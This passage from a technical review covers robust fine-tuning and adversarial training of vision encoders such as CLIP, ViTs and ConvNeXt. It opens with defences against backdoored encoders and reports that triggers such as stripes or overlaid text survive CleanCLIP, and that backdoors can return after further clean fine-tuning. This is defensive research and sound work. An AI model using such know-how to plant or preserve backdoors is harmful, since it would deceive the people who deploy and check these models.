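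For CLIP, *CleanCLIP* (2023) fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs and trains each encoder to give similar features for an input and a heavily distorted version of it. This cut the attack success rate to about 11% or less on the four attacks it tested. Singh and colleagues found that the defence depends on the trigger resembling the distortions, which include noise. Backdoors triggered by coloured stripes or overlaid text survived much better. Adding stripes to the distortions made the defence work against stripes but not against text.

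Their alternative, PAR, makes no assumption about the trigger. It pushes the features of clean images and captions away from the poisoned model's features, up to a set distance, while the usual CLIP loss restores accuracy. The table gives the percentage attack success and clean accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Backdoor | Cleaning method | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | Plain fine-tuning | 97.7 → 17.5 | 76.3 → 68.2 |
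| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | MIMIC | 97.7 → 8.1 | 76.3 → 76.8 |
| Noise patch, CLIP | CleanCLIP | 99.2 → 14.2 | 57.5 → 53.0 |
| Noise patch, CLIP | PAR | 99.2 → 6.3 | 57.5 → 53.3 |
| Striped patch, CLIP | CleanCLIP | 99.8 → 62.3 | 57.6 → 53.0 |
| Overlaid text, CLIP | CleanCLIP | 95.6 → 42.4 | 56.9 → 53.3 |
| Overlaid text, CLIP | PAR | 95.6 → 18.1 | 56.9 → 53.4 |

Some of the remaining success isn't due to the backdoor. Han and colleagues note that a clean classifier also puts 10% to 20% of triggered images in the target class on some tasks.

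Poison-then-Hide undermines the "after" figures differently, because later fine-tuning can restore the backdoor. Cleaning with MIMIC cut the backdoor's success rate below 4% in every case Jin and colleagues tried. Further fine-tuning on clean data raised it again to between 7% and 47%, depending on the model and on the encoder that guided the cleaning. With another common remedy, removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images, the success rate was 60% after the victim fine-tuned the model.

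Researchers can measure this rebound because they planted the trigger themselves. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and a low score from DECREE is weak reassurance. An untampered file from a trusted developer is therefore a better choice than a suspect encoder that someone has tried to clean.

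## Choosing a backbone and fine-tuning it for robustness

Even if nobody has tampered with an encoder, a classifier built on it will fail under PGD attacks unless it is trained to resist them. This training usually takes the least compute when a developer does it while adapting the encoder to a task. Robust fine-tuning combines the two steps by using adversarial training on the new task's images. The developer has to choose a backbone, a loss, which weights to update, and how large the perturbations should be at each stage of training. These choices depend on one another. For example, a backbone that learns well under one perturbation schedule can learn almost nothing under another.

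### Classic adversarial training and TRADES

Let $f(x)$ be the class probabilities that the model gives for image $x$ with label $y$, and let $x'$ be the attacked version of $x$. Classic adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy (CE) on the attacked image alone:

$$L_{\text{AT}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\, y\big) .$$

TRADES, the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, splits the loss in two:

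$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second is zero when the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, and $\beta$ sets how much weight this second term gets.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The classic adversarial training loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. In TRADES, the cross-entropy on the clean image is 0.105 and the KL term is 0.226, so the total loss is 0.33 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.46 with $\beta = 6$. If the model gives the correct class 0.2 both with and without the attack, the KL term is zero and the TRADES loss is just the cross-entropy on the clean image.

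The split follows from the fact that a model's error rate under attack is its ordinary error rate plus its boundary error, the share of images it classifies correctly but would misclassify after a permitted perturbation. Zhang and colleagues show with a toy example that the two parts can conflict. In the example, a line is divided into stretches of length $\varepsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker can make it misclassify all of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can raise its error rate.

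On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network trained from scratch, raising $\beta$ in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points under PGD and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. Classic adversarial training never uses the unaltered image and has no equivalent parameter, so the developer has to accept whatever clean accuracy results. TRADES needs more memory because it processes both versions of each image, but its second term needs no labels, so a developer with few labelled images could also use unlabelled ones.

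TRADES can also produce a model that only looks robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed between runs. One model had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% and 10.4%, so a developer choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have picked the worse one. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the second model's accuracy far more than PGD did, a clear sign of masked gradients.

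The problem was more common with a low $\beta$, small batches and a high learning rate. It appeared in every run with $\beta = 1$, at all five combinations of batch size and learning rate tested, but in at most one run in ten with $\beta = 6$. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns to counter the particular perturbations it trains on, since training uses the KL term both to create those perturbations and to measure the model's response to them.

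A third option, for CLIP models that classify by comparing images with text, is to fine-tune with the original image-text loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning with this loss on 100,000 web images and their captions. The resulting ViT-B/16 averaged 56.1% clean accuracy over 14 datasets and 33.6% under AutoAttack with a small perturbation budget of 1/255. Using a similar loss on ImageNet photographs and their class names brought no improvement, so the gain seems to depend on both the loss and the varied captions.

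### The cost of ten attack steps

Ten-step adversarial training takes about eleven passes per image instead of one, and TRADES adds roughly one more. For a task with 6,922 training images and 50 epochs (full runs through the training set), ten-step training raises the total from about 350,000 image passes to 3.8 million, which is only about as much computation as three ordinary epochs on ImageNet.

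Freezing the encoder and training only a linear head saves, by a rough count, less than a tenth of the computation in adversarial training, although it also needs less memory for the weight updates. The saving is small because PGD needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, so every attack step still runs backwards through the whole encoder. The developer also can't compute the features once and store them, because the attacked images change as the head changes. Cutting the attack from ten steps to seven saves about a quarter of the computation.

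Testing can take longer than fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues report that one fine-tuning run took 15 minutes to an hour on four H100 graphics processors. Testing the resulting model at a range of attack budgets took up to five minutes with Auto-PGD, but 4 to 24 hours or more with AutoAttack.

### A benchmark of 40 backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, August 2025) is the widest comparison of these choices. It covers 40 backbones fine-tuned on six small classification tasks (everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images of land use). It tests each backbone on every task with both losses and three ways of training: updating all weights for 50 epochs, doing so for only 5 epochs, and training a linear head for 50 epochs. This gives 1,440 configurations in total.

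All training used ten-step Auto-PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Each model was tested on clean images, $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and kinds of damage it had not trained on, namely $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks and common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. The table shows selected results for TRADES with all weights updated for 50 epochs. The rank is out of 80 combinations of backbone and loss, and the last column averages accuracy over all six tasks and five kinds of test.

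| Backbone | Type | Pre-training | Rank | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | Labels, ImageNet-22k | 1 | 66.0% |
| CoAtNet-2 | Hybrid | Labels, ImageNet-12k, then standard ImageNet | 2 | 62.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | Image-text pairs (CLIP) | 4 | 64.7% |
| EVA-02 Base | Transformer | Masked images | 6 | 58.7% |
| Swin-Base | Transformer | Labels, ImageNet-22k, then standard ImageNet | 8 | 60.2% |
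| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | Adversarial, standard ImageNet | 9 | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | Labels, standard ImageNet | 10 | 54.7% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | Image-text pairs (CLIP) | 30 | 42.8% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | Labels, standard ImageNet | 35 | 41.7% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | Masked images (MAE) | 38 | 36.4% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | Adversarial, standard ImageNet | 41 | 30.9% |
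| ViT-Base | Transformer | Self-distillation (DINO) | 79 | 17.8% |

Convolutional networks with supervised pre-training often did best, and a convolutional network came first on each of the six tasks. The plain vision transformers that most people download did much worse. DINO ranked low even though its frozen features work very well on clean images, so clean linear-probe accuracy is a poor guide to how well a backbone will perform after adversarial training.

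The winner's larger pre-training dataset explains its lead over the robust ConvNeXt-Base better than its lack of adversarial pre-training does. The winner was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, while all five robust backbones in the benchmark were pre-trained on the standard 1.3 million. Among the ConvNeXt-Base models pre-trained on the standard set, the robust and ordinary ones practically tied, so the winner's lead is not a case against robust pre-training.

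Robustly pre-trained backbones did best when training was restricted, taking the top four places after 5 epochs and the top eight with a linear head. However, the highest average accuracy was only 26% after 5 epochs and 30% with a linear head, compared with 66% for full fine-tuning over 50 epochs. Heuillet and colleagues describe the 50-epoch score as 61% higher than the 5-epoch one, but it is about 2.6 times as high. With a linear head, an ordinary EVA-02 Base reached 27%, close to the best robust backbone, but it ranked lower because its results varied more between tests.

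### How far to trust the rankings

TRADES beat classic adversarial training overall in the benchmark, especially for large models, but made no difference on average for pure transformers. Other evidence for TRADES is weaker. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two losses on a robust ResNet-50 and five datasets, using AutoAttack at 8/255. On average, TRADES raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

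Masked gradients could explain part of TRADES's lead in the benchmark. Heuillet and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, the value at which every run by Li and colleagues looked more robust than it was. The benchmark's much larger batches, tuned learning rates and different training attack may have prevented masking, but its tests might not have revealed masking if it occurred. The description of the tests suggests that they applied only one of AutoAttack's four attacks to each image, rotating the attacks from image to image. If so, the figures are also higher than standard AutoAttack would give.

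Heuillet and colleagues also report that a robust backbone does better when fine-tuning uses a different loss from pre-training, as in five of the six best results. But all their robust backbones came from classic adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant using TRADES. We therefore can't tell whether the improvement came from changing the loss or from TRADES itself.

The benchmark covers models of 5 to 90 million parameters and tasks with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images. Its ranking may not hold for a ViT-Large, a large dataset or a task such as segmentation. The search for settings was limited to 140 minutes per configuration, and some backbones are harder to tune than others, so a low rank may partly be due to the search ending too early. The averages can also hide complete failures. For example, a model with 75% accuracy on four tasks and zero on two would average 50%.

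### When the model never learns the task

Ngnawé and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the benchmark's, saw such failures when they fine-tuned six ordinary backbones on five tasks using classic adversarial training at a constant budget. With a budget of 4/255, a ViT-Base had a clean accuracy of 6.40% on the Aircraft dataset, which has 100 similar classes. A CLIP ViT-Base had a clean accuracy of 5.0% on Aircraft and 4.9% on a dataset of 196 car models. These networks had learned almost nothing about their tasks, so their robustness hardly mattered.

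Ordinary fine-tuning raises validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out from training) from the first epoch. In robust fine-tuning with a perturbation budget of 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256 (a set of varied everyday objects), epoch 25 on cars, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay, and longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy (correlation above 90%). The delay would also explain the poor 5-epoch results in the benchmark, because many of those runs may have ended before the models began to learn.

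A likely cause is that training for accuracy on clean images conflicts with training for resistance to attack. In *AutoLoRa* (2023), Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli found very low cosine similarity between the gradients for these two goals, so a step towards one did little for the other or even worked against it. At the start of fine-tuning, the head is random and attacks easily change an ordinary encoder's features, so the model has to learn the classes while the attack keeps disrupting the features it needs.

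The correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the low accuracy, since a difficult task could cause both. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether other causes contribute. Removing the delay and checking whether accuracy recovers gives better evidence.

### Epsilon-scheduling

Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, lets the model learn the task first. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the target budget, training at epoch $t$ uses a budget of $\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, where

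$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[4pt] 1 & t \ge T_2 . \end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues use $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$ in a run of 50 epochs. For a target of 4/255, training proceeds as follows:

1. Until epoch 12, the developer fine-tunes on unaltered images in the ordinary way.
2. From epoch 12 to epoch 37, the budget rises in a straight line. It is about 1.3/255 at epoch 20 and 2.9/255 at epoch 30.
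3. From epoch 37 to the end, the budget stays at 4/255.

They took both values from the failures. A Swin-Base on Aircraft needed 11 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning to get within a tenth of its final accuracy, and the delay under a constant budget ended around epoch 37 on average. Skipping the attack during the first stage would also save about a fifth of the computation.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of ViT-Base with a constant budget and with the schedule, on clean images and under ten-step Auto-PGD at 4/255.

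| Task | Constant, clean | Constant, robust | Scheduled, clean | Scheduled, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.40 | 2.80 | 58.60 | 13.20 |
| Cars | 12.70 | 4.90 | 73.40 | 19.10 |
| Birds | 42.82 | 15.12 | 73.40 | 23.63 |
| Dogs | 56.40 | 19.97 | 70.69 | 15.69 |
| Caltech-256 | 68.14 | 41.64 | 78.73 | 41.69 |

The schedule raised clean accuracy on every task, but it helped robust accuracy mainly where training at a constant budget had failed or nearly failed. On dogs, where the model had learned the task without the schedule, the schedule lowered robust accuracy by 4 points. Across all 30 combinations of six backbones and five tasks, the constant budget gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in 9. At 8/255, where constant-budget training failed more often, it gave higher robust accuracy in only 2 of 30. Expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets up to the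 target, was higher with the schedule in every case.

These robust accuracies come from a weaker test than AutoAttack. When Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack on Swin-Base for two of the tasks, the scheduled models' scores at 4/255 fell only from 32.0% to 31.4% on aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on cars. Masked gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the gains in those two cases. Nobody has reported the same check for the ViT-Base results in the table.

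The shape of the ramp matters a great deal. The next table shows a Swin-Base on cars at 4/255.

| Ramp begins | Full budget from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ramp | Epoch 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |
| No ramp, sudden jump | Epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

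Jumping straight to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the model had learned, and it didn't recover. Ramping too late left the model little time to become robust. Starting at epoch 5 and finishing at epoch 25 gave 5 more points of robust accuracy and 4 fewer points of clean accuracy than the standard schedule, so it is a better choice for someone who cares mostly about attacked images. These values come from one backbone and one task, so they are a starting point for tuning.

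An automatic version of the schedule starts the ramp once validation accuracy stops improving. It also avoided the failures, but its robust accuracy was a few points lower than with the standard schedule. Drawing a random budget at each epoch worked much less well. On aircraft, Swin-Base reached 30.1% clean accuracy with random budgets and 73.8% with the schedule.

### What a robust backbone still adds

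Epsilon-scheduling makes ordinary backbones usable, but not as good as robust ones, which were already adversarially trained on a large dataset. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent, on Aircraft at 4/255.

| Architecture | Ordinary, constant | Ordinary, scheduled | Robust, constant | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.4 / 2.8 | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 43.3 | 63.5 / 34.8 |
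| Swin-Base | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 | 77.2 / 49.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7.6 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 | 80.2 / 49.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 / 2.9 | 53.1 / 11.1 | 63.1 / 41.8 | 66.5 / 36.2 |

A robust ConvNeXt-Base fine-tuned with a constant budget had the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one fine-tuned with the schedule, and its robust accuracy was 24 points higher. The schedule lowered the robust accuracy of the robust backbones by 6 to 12 points, so a developer who has a robust backbone and mainly wants resistance to attack should keep the budget constant.

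This is a much larger advantage than robust backbones had in the benchmark. The robust models came from different developers, and the benchmark's average also includes clean images, corruptions and two norms that the robust backbones were not trained against. Aircraft is also an unusually hard task. On Caltech-256, the robust ConvNeXt-Base led the scheduled ordinary one by only about 6 points under attack. A developer who expects $\ell_\infty$ attacks on a difficult task has the most to gain from a robust backbone.

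### TWINS, AutoLoRA and RoLi

Three methods try to preserve a backbone's existing robustness during fine-tuning, which is why they assume that it has some. TWINS, by Liu and colleagues, uses batch normalisation, a layer found in many convolutional networks that rescales features by their mean and standard deviation. Fine-tuning normally replaces the values stored from pre-training with values from the new task. TWINS runs two copies of the network with shared weights. One copy, with output $f_{\text{new}}$, uses statistics from the current batch, and the other, with output $f_{\text{old}}$, keeps those from pre-training. Each attacked batch is split into halves $B_1$ and $B_2$, and training minimises

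$$\sum_{i \in B_1} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\text{new}}(x'_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \in B_2} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\text{old}}(x'_i),\, y_i\big) .$$

The developer discards the second copy after training. Keeping the stored statistics helps against an attacker only when the backbone is robust, because an ordinary backbone's statistics describe clean images rather than features under attack. Compared with classic adversarial training, TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.2. A standard vision transformer can't use TWINS directly, because its layer normalisation stores no statistics from pre-training. Liu and colleagues leave an extension to transformers for future work.

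They call robust pre-training "indispensable" based on a comparison at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On Caltech-256, accuracy under PGD was 31.8% when training started from random weights, 39.9% from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 48.4% from a robust one. On birds, it was 3.7%, 19.7% and 26.6%. All three networks were trained with a constant perturbation budget, the setting that suits ordinary backbones least. "Indispensable" is therefore too strong, although the Aircraft results support the claim that robust pre-training helps.

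AutoLoRA deals with the conflicting gradients by giving each goal its own weights. Its name is misleading, because LoRA usually means freezing a model and training only a small add-on. Here the encoder's weights $\theta$ all change, but only in response to attacked images. Clean images go through a branch with weights $\bar\theta + BA$, where the bar means that training doesn't update $\theta$ through this branch, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that add less than 5% to the number of trained weights. The loss is

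$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta}(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta}(x')\,\|\,f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\big) .$$

The last term brings the encoder's predictions under attack close to the branch's predictions on clean images, so the encoder still learns the task from the branch. AutoLoRA adjusts $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and the learning rate automatically, and the developer drops the branch after training. Xu and colleagues started from robust ResNets and report higher robustness than with TWINS. On an ordinary backbone, the encoder would train only on fully attacked images from the first step, which delayed learning in the constant-budget experiments. Ngnawé and colleagues note that AutoLoRA gave its worst results with ordinary pre-training.

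RoLi, a 2024 method by Hua and colleagues, first freezes the encoder and trains a linear head on attacked images, then adversarially fine-tunes the whole model, starting from that head. It resembles Kumar and colleagues' two-stage method for images unlike the training data. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, the first stage fails badly on an ordinary backbone. A linear head can only reweight features, and if an attack can move those features in almost any direction, no set of weights gives the right answers, so the second stage starts from a head that has learned little.

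### Decisions and warning signs

The table suggests where to start. "Similar classes" means tasks like aircraft or cars, and "distinct classes" means tasks like everyday objects.

| Backbone available | Compute | Task data | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | About 50 epochs | Thousands of images | Update all weights at a constant budget and compare both losses |
| Robust | A few epochs | Thousands of images | Update all weights at a constant budget, or only a linear head if memory is short, and expect low accuracy |
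| Ordinary | About 50 epochs | Thousands of images, similar classes | Update all weights with epsilon-scheduling |
| Ordinary | About 50 epochs | Thousands of images, distinct classes | Compare epsilon-scheduling with a constant budget |
| Ordinary | A few epochs | Any | Look for a robust backbone, because training may end before the model learns the task |
| Free choice of ordinary backbones | About 50 epochs | Thousands of images | Try ConvNeXt-Base with large-scale pre-training, or Swin-Base or EVA-02 if it has to be a transformer |
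| More than 90 million parameters | Any | Any | Run a small trial first, because the benchmark has no models of this size |

A developer who plots clean and robust accuracy after every epoch, on both training and validation images, can catch most failures before the final test:

- **Clean validation accuracy stays near chance for many epochs.** The budget is too large too early. Restarting with a schedule is a better use of time than waiting, because a late start usually means low final accuracy.
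- **Accuracy collapses when the budget rises.** The ramp is too steep. In the Swin-Base run with a sudden jump, more epochs did not repair the damage.
- **Clean accuracy is high at the end, but robust accuracy is low and still rising.** The ramp finished too late, and starting it earlier should help.
- **Robust accuracy peaks and then declines.** The model is overfitting to the attacked training images. Liu and colleagues found a fall from 51.8% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 with classic adversarial training, so it is worth saving the best checkpoint as well as the last.
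- **With TRADES, training accuracy on attacked images approaches or overtakes that on clean images.** Attacks should make classification harder, so this points to masked gradients. Li and colleagues found that some runs recovered without help, and they suggest a higher $\beta$, larger batches or a lower learning rate for those that don't. Running Square Attack on a few hundred validation images before choosing a checkpoint would expose the problem, since PGD accuracy can look better than usual in exactly these runs.

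## Training the backbone itself to be robust

Robust fine-tuning works best from a backbone that has already been made robust through adversarial training. One way to produce such a backbone is to train a new encoder on attacked images from the start, with as much data as the budget allows. Another, which takes less compute, is to adversarially fine-tune an encoder that people already use, such as CLIP's, for a short time.

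### Making adversarial training affordable at scale

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, present AdvXL, which spends most of its training on small images and weak attacks. For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, it has two stages:

1. Pre-training runs for 200 epochs on images shrunk to 112×112 pixels, which make 49 tokens instead of 196. Each attack is a single PGD step.
2. Fine-tuning runs for 20 epochs on 224×224 images, with three PGD steps per attack.

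Shrinking the images cut the computation to a quarter and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding 75% of the patches at random, as MAE does, saved as much computation but lowered accuracy to 46.5%. Shrinking probably works better because a smaller image still contains the whole object. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the computation and left the final robust accuracy unchanged. Without the second stage, the model reached only 39.3%.

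Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL borrows CLIP's training loss. A frozen text encoder $f_T$ turns each caption $T_i$ into a vector, and only the image encoder $f_I$ learns:

$$\min_{f_I} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(f_I(x_i + \delta),\, f_T(T_i)\big) .$$

The attack moves each image's features away from its caption, and training teaches the model to keep them close. The table shows the gains from larger models and datasets, with computation given relative to the first row. All models were also trained on standard ImageNet.

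| Model | Additional images | Computation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3× | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 11× | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, same training length | 3× | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k, longer training | 16× | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 18× | 80.5% | 62.2% |
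| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 77× | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation and added 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Training ViT-L on more varied images, with no extra training time, added 1.4 points. In the web-scale rows, the data and the length of training both change, so these rows don't show how much each contributed.

Scale also changed which architecture did best. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-Base beat ViT-B/16 under PGD by 54.2% to 52.5%, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-Large by 62.2% to 58.5%. The poor results of plain vision transformers in the 40-backbone benchmark may therefore not hold for models of this size.

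### The best ImageNet figures

AdvXL's largest model is a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, trained on DataComp-1B. Wang and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack under three norms. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values, so a budget of 75 would let an attacker turn 25 pixels from black to white.

| Model | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 2 | $\ell_1$, 75 |
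|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Modified ConvNeXt-L, tested at 320 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Modified ConvNeXt-L, tested at 224 pixels | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |

All these models were trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the last two columns measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Testing the same ConvNeXt on larger images raised its scores by 9 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 12 under $\ell_1$ attacks, presumably because a fixed total change is weaker when spread over more pixels. AdvXL's last training stage used 336-pixel images, so the fair comparison is with the 320-pixel row, which AdvXL still leads by about 14 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 13 under $\ell_1$ attacks.

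A limited search found no ImageNet result above 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, though a higher one may exist. The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard is about 9 points lower, so it doesn't show the limit of what is possible. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models in July 2026, and the best was a Swin-L with 62.12% robust accuracy.

Bunzel mainly examined how much clean accuracy robust models lose. The 30 robust models averaged 8.5 points lower than ordinary models of the same architecture, and the most robust one scored 12.2 points lower than the best ordinary model, which reaches 91.0%. AdvXL reaches 83.9%, 7.1 points below that model, so training at scale reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not eliminate it.

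AdvXL's largest run took about 12 times as much computation as the best earlier model, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the same training with full-size images and strong attacks would have taken about 250 times as much as that earlier model. Most users of pre-trained models lack the computing resources for even the run they completed.

### Vision transformers and WideResNets on CIFAR-10

WideResNets, convolutional networks with unusually wide layers, were long more adversarially robust than vision transformers on small datasets. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) suspected that the transformers lagged only because they had too little training data. They added 50 million images from a diffusion model to CIFAR-10's training set and trained with TRADES, using ten attack steps.

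The generated images greatly improved robustness. In a shorter run with a ViT-Base, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real images only, 73.8% when nine in ten training images were generated, and 73.6% with generated images alone.

| Model on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, earlier leader | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
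| ViT-Base | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-Large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-Base | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-Large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

ViT-Base matched a WideResNet three times its size when both were trained for the same length. Most of the 3.9-point lead came from training a larger transformer five times as long, and the WideResNet in this comparison was not trained for longer.

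The title also needs qualifying, because Bunzel lists a larger WideResNet from 2024 that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack with 93.6% clean accuracy. The WideResNet and the transformer differ by 0.3 points under AutoAttack, which is too small a gap on 10,000 test images to rank them by robustness. The transformer's clean accuracy is about 2 points higher, which is a clearer advantage.

### More data without adversarial training

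AdvXL's gains raise the question of whether an ordinary encoder would also become robust with enough data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a change makes the model misclassify. The average rate, in per cent, followed

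$$\text{attack success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10}(\text{number of training images}) .$$

By this formula, going from ImageNet's 1.3 million images to 22 billion lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. However, the models trained on more data also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59), and neither figure separates the two effects. Curation also seemed to matter, since the largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, and SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it.

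The word "adversarial" in the title is misleading, because the tests used visible changes such as coloured masks, noise, blur and artistic renderings, chosen without access to the model's gradients. The results are therefore little evidence of robustness to PGD or other attacks by someone who has the weights. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, yet its ImageNet accuracy is 0.0% under attacks with a budget of 2/255. Data helped AdvXL because it trained on adversarially perturbed versions of every image.

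### TeCoA and FARE

Adversarially fine-tuning an existing encoder takes much less compute than adversarially training one from scratch. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced the first such method for CLIP, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), and reported an average robustness gain of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version trained against attacks of only two PGD steps at 1/255, and later work got better results with ten steps.

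TeCoA treats CLIP as a classifier. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the frozen text encoder, and $t_k$ the sentence "a photo of a ..." completed with the name of class $k$. The score for class $k$ is $f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$, and training minimises the usual classification loss on attacked images $z$:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}} .$$

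*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this loss. It involves only the class names in the training set, usually ImageNet's, so training can distort the features that distinguish other things. It also depends only on the direction of the feature vector $\phi(x)$, so training could double the vector's length without changing the loss. A language model that takes the features directly as input would then receive very different values.

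Their alternative, Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and pulls the features of attacked images towards the original features of the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Both methods start from the published CLIP weights. To compare them, Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 with each method for two epochs on ImageNet, using ten PGD steps. Each run took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

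### Why FARE can replace CLIP without retraining

LLaVA's language model learned to interpret the features of one particular CLIP encoder. A replacement encoder works only if it produces nearly the same features. FARE's loss enforces this because the clean image is itself one of the permitted versions $z$, so

$$\big\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 \le L_{\text{FARE}} .$$

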